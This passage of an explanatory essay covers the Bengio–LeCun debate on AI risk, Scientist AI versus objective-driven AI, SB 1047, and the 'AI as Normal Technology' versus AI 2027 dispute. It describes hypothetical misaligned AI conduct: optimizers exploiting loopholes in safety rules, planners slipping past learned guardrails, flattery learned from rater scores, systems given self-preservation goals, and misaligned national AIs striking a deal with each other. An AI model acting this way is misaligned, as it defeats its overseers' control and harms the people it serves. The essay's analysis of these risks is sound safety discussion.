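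In late November, Hinton complained that LeCun gave great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of equally qualified people. If LeCun puts the risk at one in 10,000 and gives Hinton's 10 per cent a tenth of the weight, his estimate rises about a hundredfold, to 1 per cent. If Hinton gives LeCun's figure the same weight, his estimate falls only to 9 per cent. Averaging raises low estimates proportionally much more than it lowers high ones, so it favours the person who is more worried. That makes sense if the high estimates come from good reasoning, but anyone can raise an average by announcing a large number.

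### Bengio's replies to 13 objections

Bengio's July 2024 essay responds in turn to 13 arguments he had met in a year of debates, many of them with LeCun. His general answer is that nobody can show how to control even current general-purpose systems, and that with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

Bengio starts with people who say that human-level AI is impossible or centuries away because AI only predicts the next word or lacks true intelligence. He thinks what matters is what a system can do and what it is trying to do. As evidence of progress, he shows machines passing the human level on one benchmark after another between 2000 and 2024. A skeptic can accept his point but doubt the benchmarks, since the memorized newspaper articles suggest how a model might do well on a test without the ability it is supposed to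 measure. That doubt is weaker when a model solves problems it can't have seen.

Others accept that AGI is possible but think it is decades away and regulation can wait. Bengio answers that nobody knows the date, and that laws and treaties can take decades too. He thinks the missing step might be to combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. LeCun's estimate of how much experience language models lack is a better reply than doubt about the date. By his figures, a person would need 170,000 years to read a model's training text, yet a four-year-old has already taken in far more data through the eyes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks the calculation. At 20 megabytes a second, four years of waking life bring in 1.7 million billion bytes, roughly 85 times the text if each token (a word or part of a word)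 takes two bytes. Another published figure for the optic nerve's data rate would cut this to about nine times. Both figures show a gap, but not how long it will last, since companies can train models on video.

The next objection is that machines may match people but never far surpass them. Bengio replies that matching the best AI researchers would be enough. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of such a system at once, and they might get from AGI to superintelligence in months. A skeptic's best answer is that research also involves waiting for experiments. If half of a project's time is spent thinking and half waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast thinkers would only double its speed. If nine tenths is spent thinking, they would speed it up tenfold. Bengio's timeline of months therefore depends on how much AI research a machine could do without running experiments.

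Bengio tells people who expect superintelligent machines to be kind that bargains hold only while neither side can be sure of defeating the other, and he gives the example of Europeans in the Americas. Skeptics can ask, as Thorstad does, why a machine trained on human writing would lack ordinary moral concerns. But Bengio's simplest scenario for a hostile machine doesn't depend on the answer, because he thinks a few people who would welcome rule by AI might give it the goal of preserving itself.

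Bengio gives his most technical argument in reply to people who trust companies and existing laws. Engineers give an AI system a goal, *G*, and a safety specification, *S*, which describes in ordinary language what it must not do. If *G* is easy to achieve under every reading of *S*, there is no problem. If it is hard, the system has to search, and it will tend to find a reading that satisfies the letter of *S* but not its spirit. Suppose a warehouse system has to cut costs without breaking any rule that protects employees. To save 5 per cent, it dims the lights, but to save 50 per cent, it may dismiss the staff and rehire them as contractors, to whom the rules don't apply. LeCun answers that people find loopholes and close them, as they did at Facebook. Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts against a system cleverer than the best legal team. Skeptics could also reply that only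 a determined optimizer would hunt for loopholes, and that a system that understands the spirit of a rule might report that it can't reach 50 per cent.

Bengio then addresses people who want to develop AI faster for its benefits. He would accept a later cure for cancer in return for a lower risk that everyone dies. The accelerationists' best argument is that people will also die because of delay. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent one death in 20, a year's delay would lead to 3 million more deaths. But 3 million is less than 0.04 per cent of the world's population, so counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by just 0.04 percentage points. An accelerationist has to argue that a delay would reduce the risk by less than that, or that it would do harm by giving the lead to someone more reckless.

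People have also asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from current human rights violations. He replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to stop because child labour also needs attention, and that both groups want governments to protect the public. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) explains why critics refuse the alliance, arguing that a powerful technology elite promotes the talk of doom and that people who care most about the far future would willingly sacrifice people alive today to prevent an extinction. This criticism fits some donors better than it fits Bengio, who warns of a danger that may be only a few years away.

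Some objections concern what governments can do. Bengio responds to worries about rivalry with China by saying that everyone loses if a machine escapes control, but he admits that leaders may fear a familiar enemy more than a speculative machine. That admission is close to the best answer skeptics could give. He also suggests that countries could verify each other's compliance with a treaty if chips were built to run only approved code. This plan weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a project that takes 10,000 chips now will take about ten in a decade. Others think regulation is hopeless because the knowledge is already out, and Bengio replies that even lowering the probability of catastrophe would be a gain. The best response is that a badly aimed rule can strengthen the largest companies without lowering that probability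 at all.

LeCun makes his strongest case on the remaining policy question, open release. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in closed AI systems a much bigger danger than everything else. Bengio had told Business Insider that it was his second-biggest worry, after extinction, so they differ less on this than it seems. Bengio grants that open models may do more good than harm for now, because academics can study them, but he fears that a hostile AI could release a deadly virus without any risk of catching it. In posts collected on Hugging Face, LeCun makes two good points in reply: making a biological weapon takes difficult laboratory work, and an AI that finds security flaws in software helps people fix them. But a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a software company can send out a repair overnight.

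The last two objections are about probability. The first compares fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should make a person believe in God. Bengio replies that the risk isn't tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. Skeptics reply that insurers can use records of past fires, but there is no comparable data on human extinction. This leads to the second objection, that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Bengio agrees that such estimates shouldn't decide policy alone, and he trusts them about as much as economists' long-term forecasts. That comparison is generous to the extinction estimates, because people can eventually check an economist's forecast. Skeptics could also say that it's hard to know which precautions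 would reduce a risk of unknown size.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the same researchers argued over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

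Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill in an open letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and predicted that it would burden only the few companies able to build such models. LeCun had already rejected the principle behind the bill. He said in TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* that regulating AI research and development makes no sense. He predicted that making developers liable for what others did with their models would stop them releasing open models and end innovation. Ng compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and said that lawmakers should regulate the blender.

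Few start-ups would ever have spent $100 million on training a model. The opponents' better argument was that the law could have hurt small companies it didn't cover. Many of them build on models that Meta gives away, and Meta might have stopped releasing those models for fear of lawsuits. The comparison with motors is weaker, because a motor can't help an amateur design a bomb, as some fear an AI model could.

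Ng claimed that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to get strict rules passed. If so, they should have welcomed this bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic said, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Elon Musk supported it although he owned an AI company. The simple version of Ng's claim doesn't fit what OpenAI and Google did, but LeCun's milder version could still be true, since a company might like the idea of regulation and dislike a particular bill.

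The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, which was close to Bengio's argument. But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a small model in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one doing something trivial, which was nearer to Ng's view. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It leaves out the shutdown requirement and the duty of care that LeCun and Ng had attacked, so no one knows whether those would have driven open models out of California.

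## Bengio and LeCun in 2026 on whether AI systems should have goals

In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook about something Bengio had said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. As LeCun summarized it, Bengio wanted AI systems to make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires, and he offered an idealized human scientist as the model to copy. LeCun answered, in a reply that the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He recommended giving AI systems goals and building them so that they could do nothing except pursue those goals within safety limits.

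Bengio replied that he opposed hidden and uncontrolled goals. He also accepted a restatement of his position by another researcher, Balázs Kégl.

The misunderstanding was partly Bengio's fault, as he admitted two months later to the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He said his talks had concentrated on predictors without goals, whereas companies want agents, meaning systems that act to achieve goals. But Bengio had already presented goal-free AI as a first step towards safer agents in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). He said much the same at Mila on 5 February 2026, in the talk before LeCun's, according to a participant's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). When asked whether removing agency would limit what a system could do, he answered that people could build agents on top of the predictor and control their goals.

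The word "objective" also has two meanings here. Engineers train a weather model by adjusting it until its forecasts match past weather, so it has a training objective, but it does nothing to bring about rain. A thermostat has a target temperature and acts to reach it. LeCun is right that Bengio's system needs a training objective. Bengio wants to prevent a system from acquiring an objective that nobody chose and that it acts to reach.

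### How LeCun's design works

LeCun (2022) set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and he now calls it objective-driven AI. It acts in five steps:

1. A perception module turns camera images or other input into an estimate of the present situation.
2. An "actor" proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the situations those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predictions. Some terms measure how far the task is from completion, and others, the guardrails, add a cost for anything dangerous along the way.
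5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, carries out the first action of the best plan it finds, and starts again.

The world model learns mostly from video. It doesn't predict every pixel, just as a physicist doesn't need to follow each molecule to predict the pressure of a gas. All the system's preferences are in the cost module, so the world model has no goals in the thermostat's sense, and LeCun's own design therefore contains a large goal-free predictor.

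LeCun calls his design safe by construction. Safety training makes a chatbot less likely to give a harmful answer, but he thinks some prompt will always get around it. In his design, the guardrails affect the score of every plan, whatever the user types.

At the Mila workshop, Mahmoud Assran described a robot arm that plans in this way. Its world model had learned from more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data. The robot tried out many movements in the model and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It could position its hand to within about 4 centimetres, but it needed extra pictures of the intermediate stages to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The robot only had to minimize the difference between a prediction and a picture, which is much easier to define than the safety of the people in the room.

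### How Bengio's design works

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed version. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true.

The first step is to prepare the training data so that claims are attributed to the people who made them. If somebody has written that the earth is flat, the data will contain the statement "Author A wrote that the earth is flat", which is true even though the earth is not flat. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations can be recorded as facts. For each attributed claim, the system must consider the possibility that it is true, along with other explanations, such as that the author was mistaken or wanted to sell something.

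The Predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given its initial plausibility and the evidence. Suppose a software company announces that a security patch is safe, and the Predictor initially gives this a 50 per cent probability. If companies make this claim for 99 per cent of safe patches and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, the announcement raises the probability only to 55 per cent. If the patch then passes a test that 95 per cent of safe patches and 10 per cent of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to 92 per cent. A chatbot that imitated company announcements would have called the patch safe from the start.

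Bengio and colleagues also forbid engineers to train the Predictor on the effects of its own answers. A system rewarded for correctly forecasting bank failures could score well by issuing a forecast that starts a run on the bank. The Predictor therefore learns from a fixed set of past data, and engineers may add later events only for a future training run. They also may not choose between versions based on how well each did in use. Companies would find that rule hard to follow, since they normally keep the version their customers prefer.

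A scaffold of ordinary code around the Predictor receives the user's goal and proposes actions. Before carrying out an action, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that the action will cause particular harms, and a guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high.

### One request in both designs

*AI Safety* (2026) illustrates Bengio's design with a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The same example can illustrate LeCun's design. Suppose a hospital manager asks a system to close a security hole in the patient-record software by morning, and the system considers three plans. The numbers are invented.

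| Plan | Chance that the hole stays open | Minutes without records | Total cost in LeCun's design | Chance that a patient comes to harm | Odds of harm compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch at once | 5% | 20 | 25 | 2% | 4 times as high |
| Test it on a copy and install it at 4 a.m. | 8% | 2 | 10 | 0.1% | One fifth as high |
| Switch the record system off | 0% | 480 | 480 | 30% | 85 times as high |

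In LeCun's design, each percentage point in the second column adds a penalty of 1, and so does each minute without records. The penalty for minutes without records is the guardrail. It leads the system to test the patch first, for a total penalty of 10. Without it, the system would switch everything off, because that is certain to close the hole.

In Bengio's design, the scaffold draws up the three plans and the Predictor estimates the probability that each will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the risk from doing nothing, which here is a 0.5 per cent chance that hackers get in and a patient is harmed as a result. (They use the logarithm of the odds ratio, but the ratio itself is easier to read.) If the designers allow at most twice the odds of harm from doing nothing, the guardrail blocks the first and third plans, and the scaffold tests the patch first.

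The designs agree because the numbers are right, but each can go wrong differently. Suppose the manager insists that security matters most, and an engineer sets a penalty of 100 for each percentage point in the second column. The totals are now 802 for testing first, 520 for installing at once and 480 for switching off the records, so the system switches off the records because that has the lowest total. Choosing the penalty for the coffee robot poses the same difficulty. LeCun could avoid it by making the guardrail an absolute limit, and his Facebook post suggests that he wants one.

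Bengio's limit depends on how dangerous it is to do nothing. If doing nothing carries a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the guardrail blocks a plan with a one-in-100,000 chance, which most hospitals would accept. If hackers have already broken in and the chance of harm without action is 20 per cent, it allows a plan with a 30 per cent chance. Engineers would have to adjust the limit to the situation or add a second one.

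### Byrnes on who writes the cost terms

Byrnes, who also analysed the Munk Debate, argued that LeCun's 2022 paper leaves the alignment problem unsolved because LeCun says where the safety terms go but not how to write terms that would make a powerful machine care about people.

The hospital example shows why this is hard. Minutes without records are easy to count, but the manager really cares about the patients. A planner could keep the system online all night with yesterday's records, and the count would stay at zero while nurses gave out-of-date doses. Engineers could add a rule against old records, but the planner might then find another loophole they had missed. To stop this for good, they would need a term for the patients' safety, and nobody knows how to compute that reliably from a world model's abstract summary of a hospital.

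They could train a network to recognize danger from examples, but the planner would find its weak spots, as Bengio had warned in 2019. If the network passes one harmful plan in 100,000 and the planner considers a million harmful plans, about ten will get through, and one of those may also rank best by the planner's objective. Another speaker at the Mila workshop reported a harmless version of the problem. When researchers trained a robot inside a learned world model, with separate rewards for picking up, lifting and placing an object, it never moved on from picking up.

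LeCun had already said in 2019 that only incompetent designers would omit the safeguards, and he expects engineers to improve them by testing weak machines before building strong ones. According to The Decoder, he also expects machines to have a form of morality one day, which will depend on how people define the machines' goals and guardrails. Byrnes could agree with all of this and still ask how to define those goals and guardrails.

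Byrnes is right that the 2022 paper doesn't contain one. Engineers may still find one, and LeCun's design at least gives them a definite place to put it, which a chatbot lacks. Testing weak machines should also reveal many bad terms, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that only a stronger planner would discover.

Bengio's design has an advantage here because the scaffold can query the Predictor in plain language about whether a patient will be harmed. A Predictor with an accurate model of hospitals would assign a high probability of harm to the plan with yesterday's records, even if nobody had thought of that plan. But somebody still has to decide which harms to include in the queries, and a scaffold that searches through enough plans will also find some that the Predictor misjudges. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers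 of agents, including the search for loopholes.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The usual objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues described this procedure in 2025, and Bengio told Wiblin that he wants to build agents from the Predictor in a similar way. The objection is correct, but it refutes only the simple version of Bengio's proposal that LeCun attacked. In an agent built this way, the user chooses the goal and can read it.

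*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* strengthens the objection. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the work, and that agent might be dangerous even though the system itself had no goals. Bengio responds by treating the release of an answer as an action like any other, so the guardrail can withhold instructions that are likely to cause harm. This helps only if the Predictor foresees the danger and nobody removes the guardrail, and Bengio acknowledges that preventing its removal will take laws and international agreements.

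Bengio and colleagues also have to show that training won't produce a hidden agent by accident. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to consistently call many harmful actions safe across many questions, and they expect very few Predictors with a given level of error to do this. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. If one in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply it by 100 billion, the limit is 10 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring.

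The argument therefore depends on how far training can favour the dangerous cases. Bengio and colleagues think it favours them only slightly, because nothing in the training rewards harm. In his Mila talk, Bengio used the game of Go to show how unlikely a system is to pursue a goal by luck. If each good move has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of 100 in a row is one in 10²⁰⁰. But a Go program easily makes 100 good moves in a row, because one learned skill produces them all. Similarly, a Predictor that had learned to underrate slow-acting harms would make thousands of consistent mistakes without needing a plan. The theorem assumes that training doesn't favour such patterns much, which researchers would have to test on real systems.

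The theorem also covers less than the phrase "safe by design" suggests. It applies to a single Predictor and does not cover misuse, ordinary errors from lack of data, or the safety of agents built on top. Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics works for an agent, but that he hadn't talked much about this part of the work. Bengio and colleagues also list the requirements that a method for rewriting the training data must meet, but they have not supplied a finished method.

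Even a complete Scientist AI might lose to less careful competitors. A commenter on the Wiblin interview imagined two armies, one whose system tells soldiers where to aim and one whose system aims and fires by itself. The second army would probably win, however truthful the first army's system was. Another commenter thought Scientist AI more promising in a world that had already banned superintelligence. Bengio's hope of building agents from the Predictor would narrow the gap, but every check takes time, which gives a company in a race a reason to skip it.

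### How much they agree

LeCun wrote in the Facebook post that he and Bengio agree on one point, that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but they give different reasons. LeCun says these models have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Bengio says that imitation gives them human drives such as self-preservation, and that further training to please users adds goals nobody intended. If a chatbot praised a foolish business plan, LeCun would say it was copying the flatterers in its training data, and Bengio would add that human raters gave flattering answers higher marks. Companies do train chatbots on such ratings, so LeCun's explanation leaves out an important part of the process.

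LeCun also gives a mathematical argument that the models are unreliable. In a set of slides, LeCun (2023) supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 per cent, the probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but a model can write a wrong step and then correct it. The argument is also about accuracy, and an inaccurate system isn't necessarily dangerous.

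Hinton had moved closer to LeCun on design in August 2025. At a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed giving AI systems something like "maternal instincts", so that they would care about people even after becoming more intelligent than them. He cited a baby and its mother as an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, which was to build in empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler rules, such as not running people over.

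Hinton and LeCun agree that engineers should fix some motives in the machine and not rely on its intelligence to supply them. LeCun's position is notable because he and Zador had argued in 2019 that machines would be safe because they lacked the instincts evolution gave to animals. Hinton said he didn't know how to build the instinct to care about people and presented it as an urgent research problem, while LeCun thinks he has the architecture for it. Byrnes's question about the cost terms applies to both, because "care about people" is at least as hard to put into code as "keep the patients safe".

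Bengio has also become more hopeful. He told Fortune (2026) that he had felt desperate about AI three years earlier but was now very confident that people could build systems without hidden goals. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. This resembles LeCun's long-standing fear of concentrated power, though LeCun wants open models to prevent it and Bengio wants treaties.

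They still disagree about how hard the remaining work is and how soon people need it. At the Delhi summit, LeCun complained of overblown expectations, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) had pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and a house cat can plan complex actions, while AI was nowhere near human level. Bengio also doubts that AGI is a useful milestone, because AI is very good at some things and poor at others, but he concluded in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) that AI might already have dangerous capabilities.

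Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, and he asked companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale Scientist AI would cost billions. LeCun sees less need to hurry, because he expects language models to reach a dead end before they become dangerous and expects his own design to replace them. If he is wrong about the dead end, companies will have built very powerful systems of a kind he calls unsafe, and his design may arrive too late to help.

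## The essay AI as Normal Technology and the replies from AI safety writers

LeCun and Bengio disagree about how to build an AI system that people can trust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more depends on the people around the system, such as the firms that buy it, the regulators who license it and the engineers who decide what it can access. The essay sets out a worldview and doesn't try to answer every objection.

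"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything. The essay describes present AI as a tool, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends that people treat it as one. A reader can accept the description and reject the prediction. The prediction is harder to separate from the recommendation, because whether AI stays a tool depends partly on people insisting on keeping control of it. A government that handed its decisions over to AI would be ignoring the recommendation and also making the prediction wrong.

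### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, where he calls the last two stages early adoption and adaptation.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
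| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Making a product reliable enough for real work |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning what the products are good for and where they fail |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organizations, habits and laws change to fit | Extreme personalization | Redesigning workplaces and rules |

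Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners saved little from electrification alone, and gained much more once they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether someone will commit a crime, to help make decisions about them. Most of these programs used simple statistical methods that were decades old. The software company Epic built a more complicated tool to predict sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was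 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

The same caution slows product development. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies had to improve them on real roads without killing people. Test scores can hide how far a system is from practical use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorized law much more than the skills a lawyer uses with clients. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis from Second Thoughts, identifies this gap between test scores and practical use as the basis for the essay's claim that people overestimate both present AI and its rate of progress.

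Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks of AI both come mainly from deployment, so their argument does not require invention to slow down.

### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on a distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI one of those tools, so they doubt that it will be much more capable than people who use AI. They think few real tasks are like chess, where speed gives a machine an overwhelming advantage. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

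Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. For this to lead to a loss of control, AI systems would have to acquire power and then use it against people. Risk proponents mostly try to prevent the harmful use through alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the systems from acquiring the power.

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it for odd behaviour, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, make its actions reversible, and give it access only to what its task requires. They argue that much of the protection should lie outside the model. A model can't detect whether the persuasive email it writes is for a shop or a fraudster, but a spam filter can catch the fraud when it arrives. They expect companies to want such controls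 because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and they want regulators to act where that incentive fails.

"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, over nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It argues that too many people already know how to build the models for nonproliferation to work. It also argues that if thousands of products relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

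### AI 2027 and the case for "abnormal"

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean had coincidentally published "AI 2027" two weeks before the essay appeared. The political scientist Henry Farrell notes in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* that the columnist Ezra Klein used the two texts to represent different views of AI.

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarizes the scenario. AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race full of corporate espionage. AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research, and politicians and armed forces come to rely on the results. In the worst ending, each country uses a misaligned system to defend itself against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other.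 In a better one, mediocre controls help people survive long enough to muddle through.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as Alexander's work. Alexander expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, with AI systems doing the research that makes the next systems better. He thinks this would make any present estimate of what AI can't do worthless. He also raises separate objections to the essay's premises, which are worth considering even if one doubts his forecast.

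### How fast people take it up

Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. He cites studies in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Many of these doctors typed in a treatment plan and asked what they had missed, without any hospital committee buying a system. He also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. After a brief shutdown, millions of people went back to asking it for facts.

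Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

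The guide also explains why the change feels faster than it is. People who took up the internet in the 1990s often had years to think about it while computers became cheaper. With AI, anyone who hears of a new use can try it the same day, so even people who decide against it have to keep making that decision. A commenter on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter accepted that access statistics can mislead, but thought the newsletter underestimated the speed of change because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost any other companies' on record.

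Alexander described a world in which fear of small inaccuracies delays AI for decades, which is a stronger claim than the essay makes. Narayanan and Kapoor had described such delays only in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and they had cited chatbots that companies released with obvious faults. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment.

Alexander's other point is better. The scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies need nobody's approval to use their own models for research. Evidence about hospitals and courts has little bearing on them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they left military AI out of the essay, so their evidence covers only part of what worries Alexander. Even if both sides dropped the word "normal", they would still disagree about whether to focus on the average user or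 the boldest one.

Slow diffusion also doesn't stop criminals from using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, so they base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares.

### Whether people are near the limit

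Alexander thinks the word "intelligence" is worth keeping even though nobody can measure it on a single scale. He cites a satirical paper that uses the opposite reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is certainly larger than a human, even though it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is. Similarly, he says, Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can settle whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein.

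This is a good answer to the complaint about measurement, though Alexander doubts that much depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that AI may become more and more capable, but they dispute how much extra power this would give it over people who also have AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that some error in forecasting is unavoidable and that people are already close to the minimum. Alexander replied that there is no fixed human level of forecasting ability. Research that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began around 1985 identified "superforecasters", who did better than earlier experts, and teams with better methods later improved on their results. Alexander added that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for the best possible forecasting scores.

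An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides had trouble understanding each other. Suppose the best reading of the evidence gives the favourite in each of many elections a 70 per cent chance of winning. Forecasts are often scored by squaring the gap between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 70 per cent will average 0.21, and someone who always says 60 per cent will average 0.22. No machine, however clever, could beat 0.21 on average with the same evidence. But if better polls showed that half of the favourites had a 90 per cent chance and the other half only 50 per cent, a forecaster who used them would average 0.17.

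Narayanan and Kapoor were referring to the small gap between 0.22 and 0.21. They explain in the guide that the minimum falls as data improves. People with simple tools can get close to it, they say, because huge amounts of computation don't improve forecasting as they do chess. Alexander's history of better methods fits this view quite well. He refuted the idea that human biology sets the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had never held that idea, although their remark that people are near the limit invited the misreading.

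"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't prove its case, though. A machine that could read every local newspaper might find evidence people would never have time to look for, and improve its forecasting score from 0.21 to 0.17 while the human team was still waiting for a poll. Two examples also can't establish that most important tasks leave little room for improvement. Alexander granted that forecasting was a good example for the essay's argument, but suggested energy generation as a field where the limit is probably much further off.

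One reader who agreed with his reply overall thought his examples supported the opposite conclusion, because athletes keep breaking records but by smaller and smaller margins, and Einstein wasn't enormously cleverer than Newton. The reader suggested arguing instead that AI may be different because its ability depends on things like the number of computer chips in a building, which is still far from any physical limit.

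### AI research done by AI

Narayanan and Kapoor give little space to recursive self-improvement, which is Alexander's main concern. They note that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but doubt that ideas improve at the same rate. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

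Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment. The curves he predicts are also continuous, but very steep, and he compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. In his view, continuous progress is reassuring only if it is also slow.

He also questions the lesson the essay draws from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, so the decades that the cars took may only show how inefficiently machines learned from experience. If machines learn more efficiently, companies will need much less testing on real roads. This answers the essay's claim directly, but it doesn't show that the improvement is near. The reader who objected to the athletes had also taught people to ride motorcycles. Learners briefly turn the handlebars left to go right, without being taught to and without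 realizing it. They may be relying on abilities that evolution gave them, which a machine wouldn't get just by learning from fewer examples.

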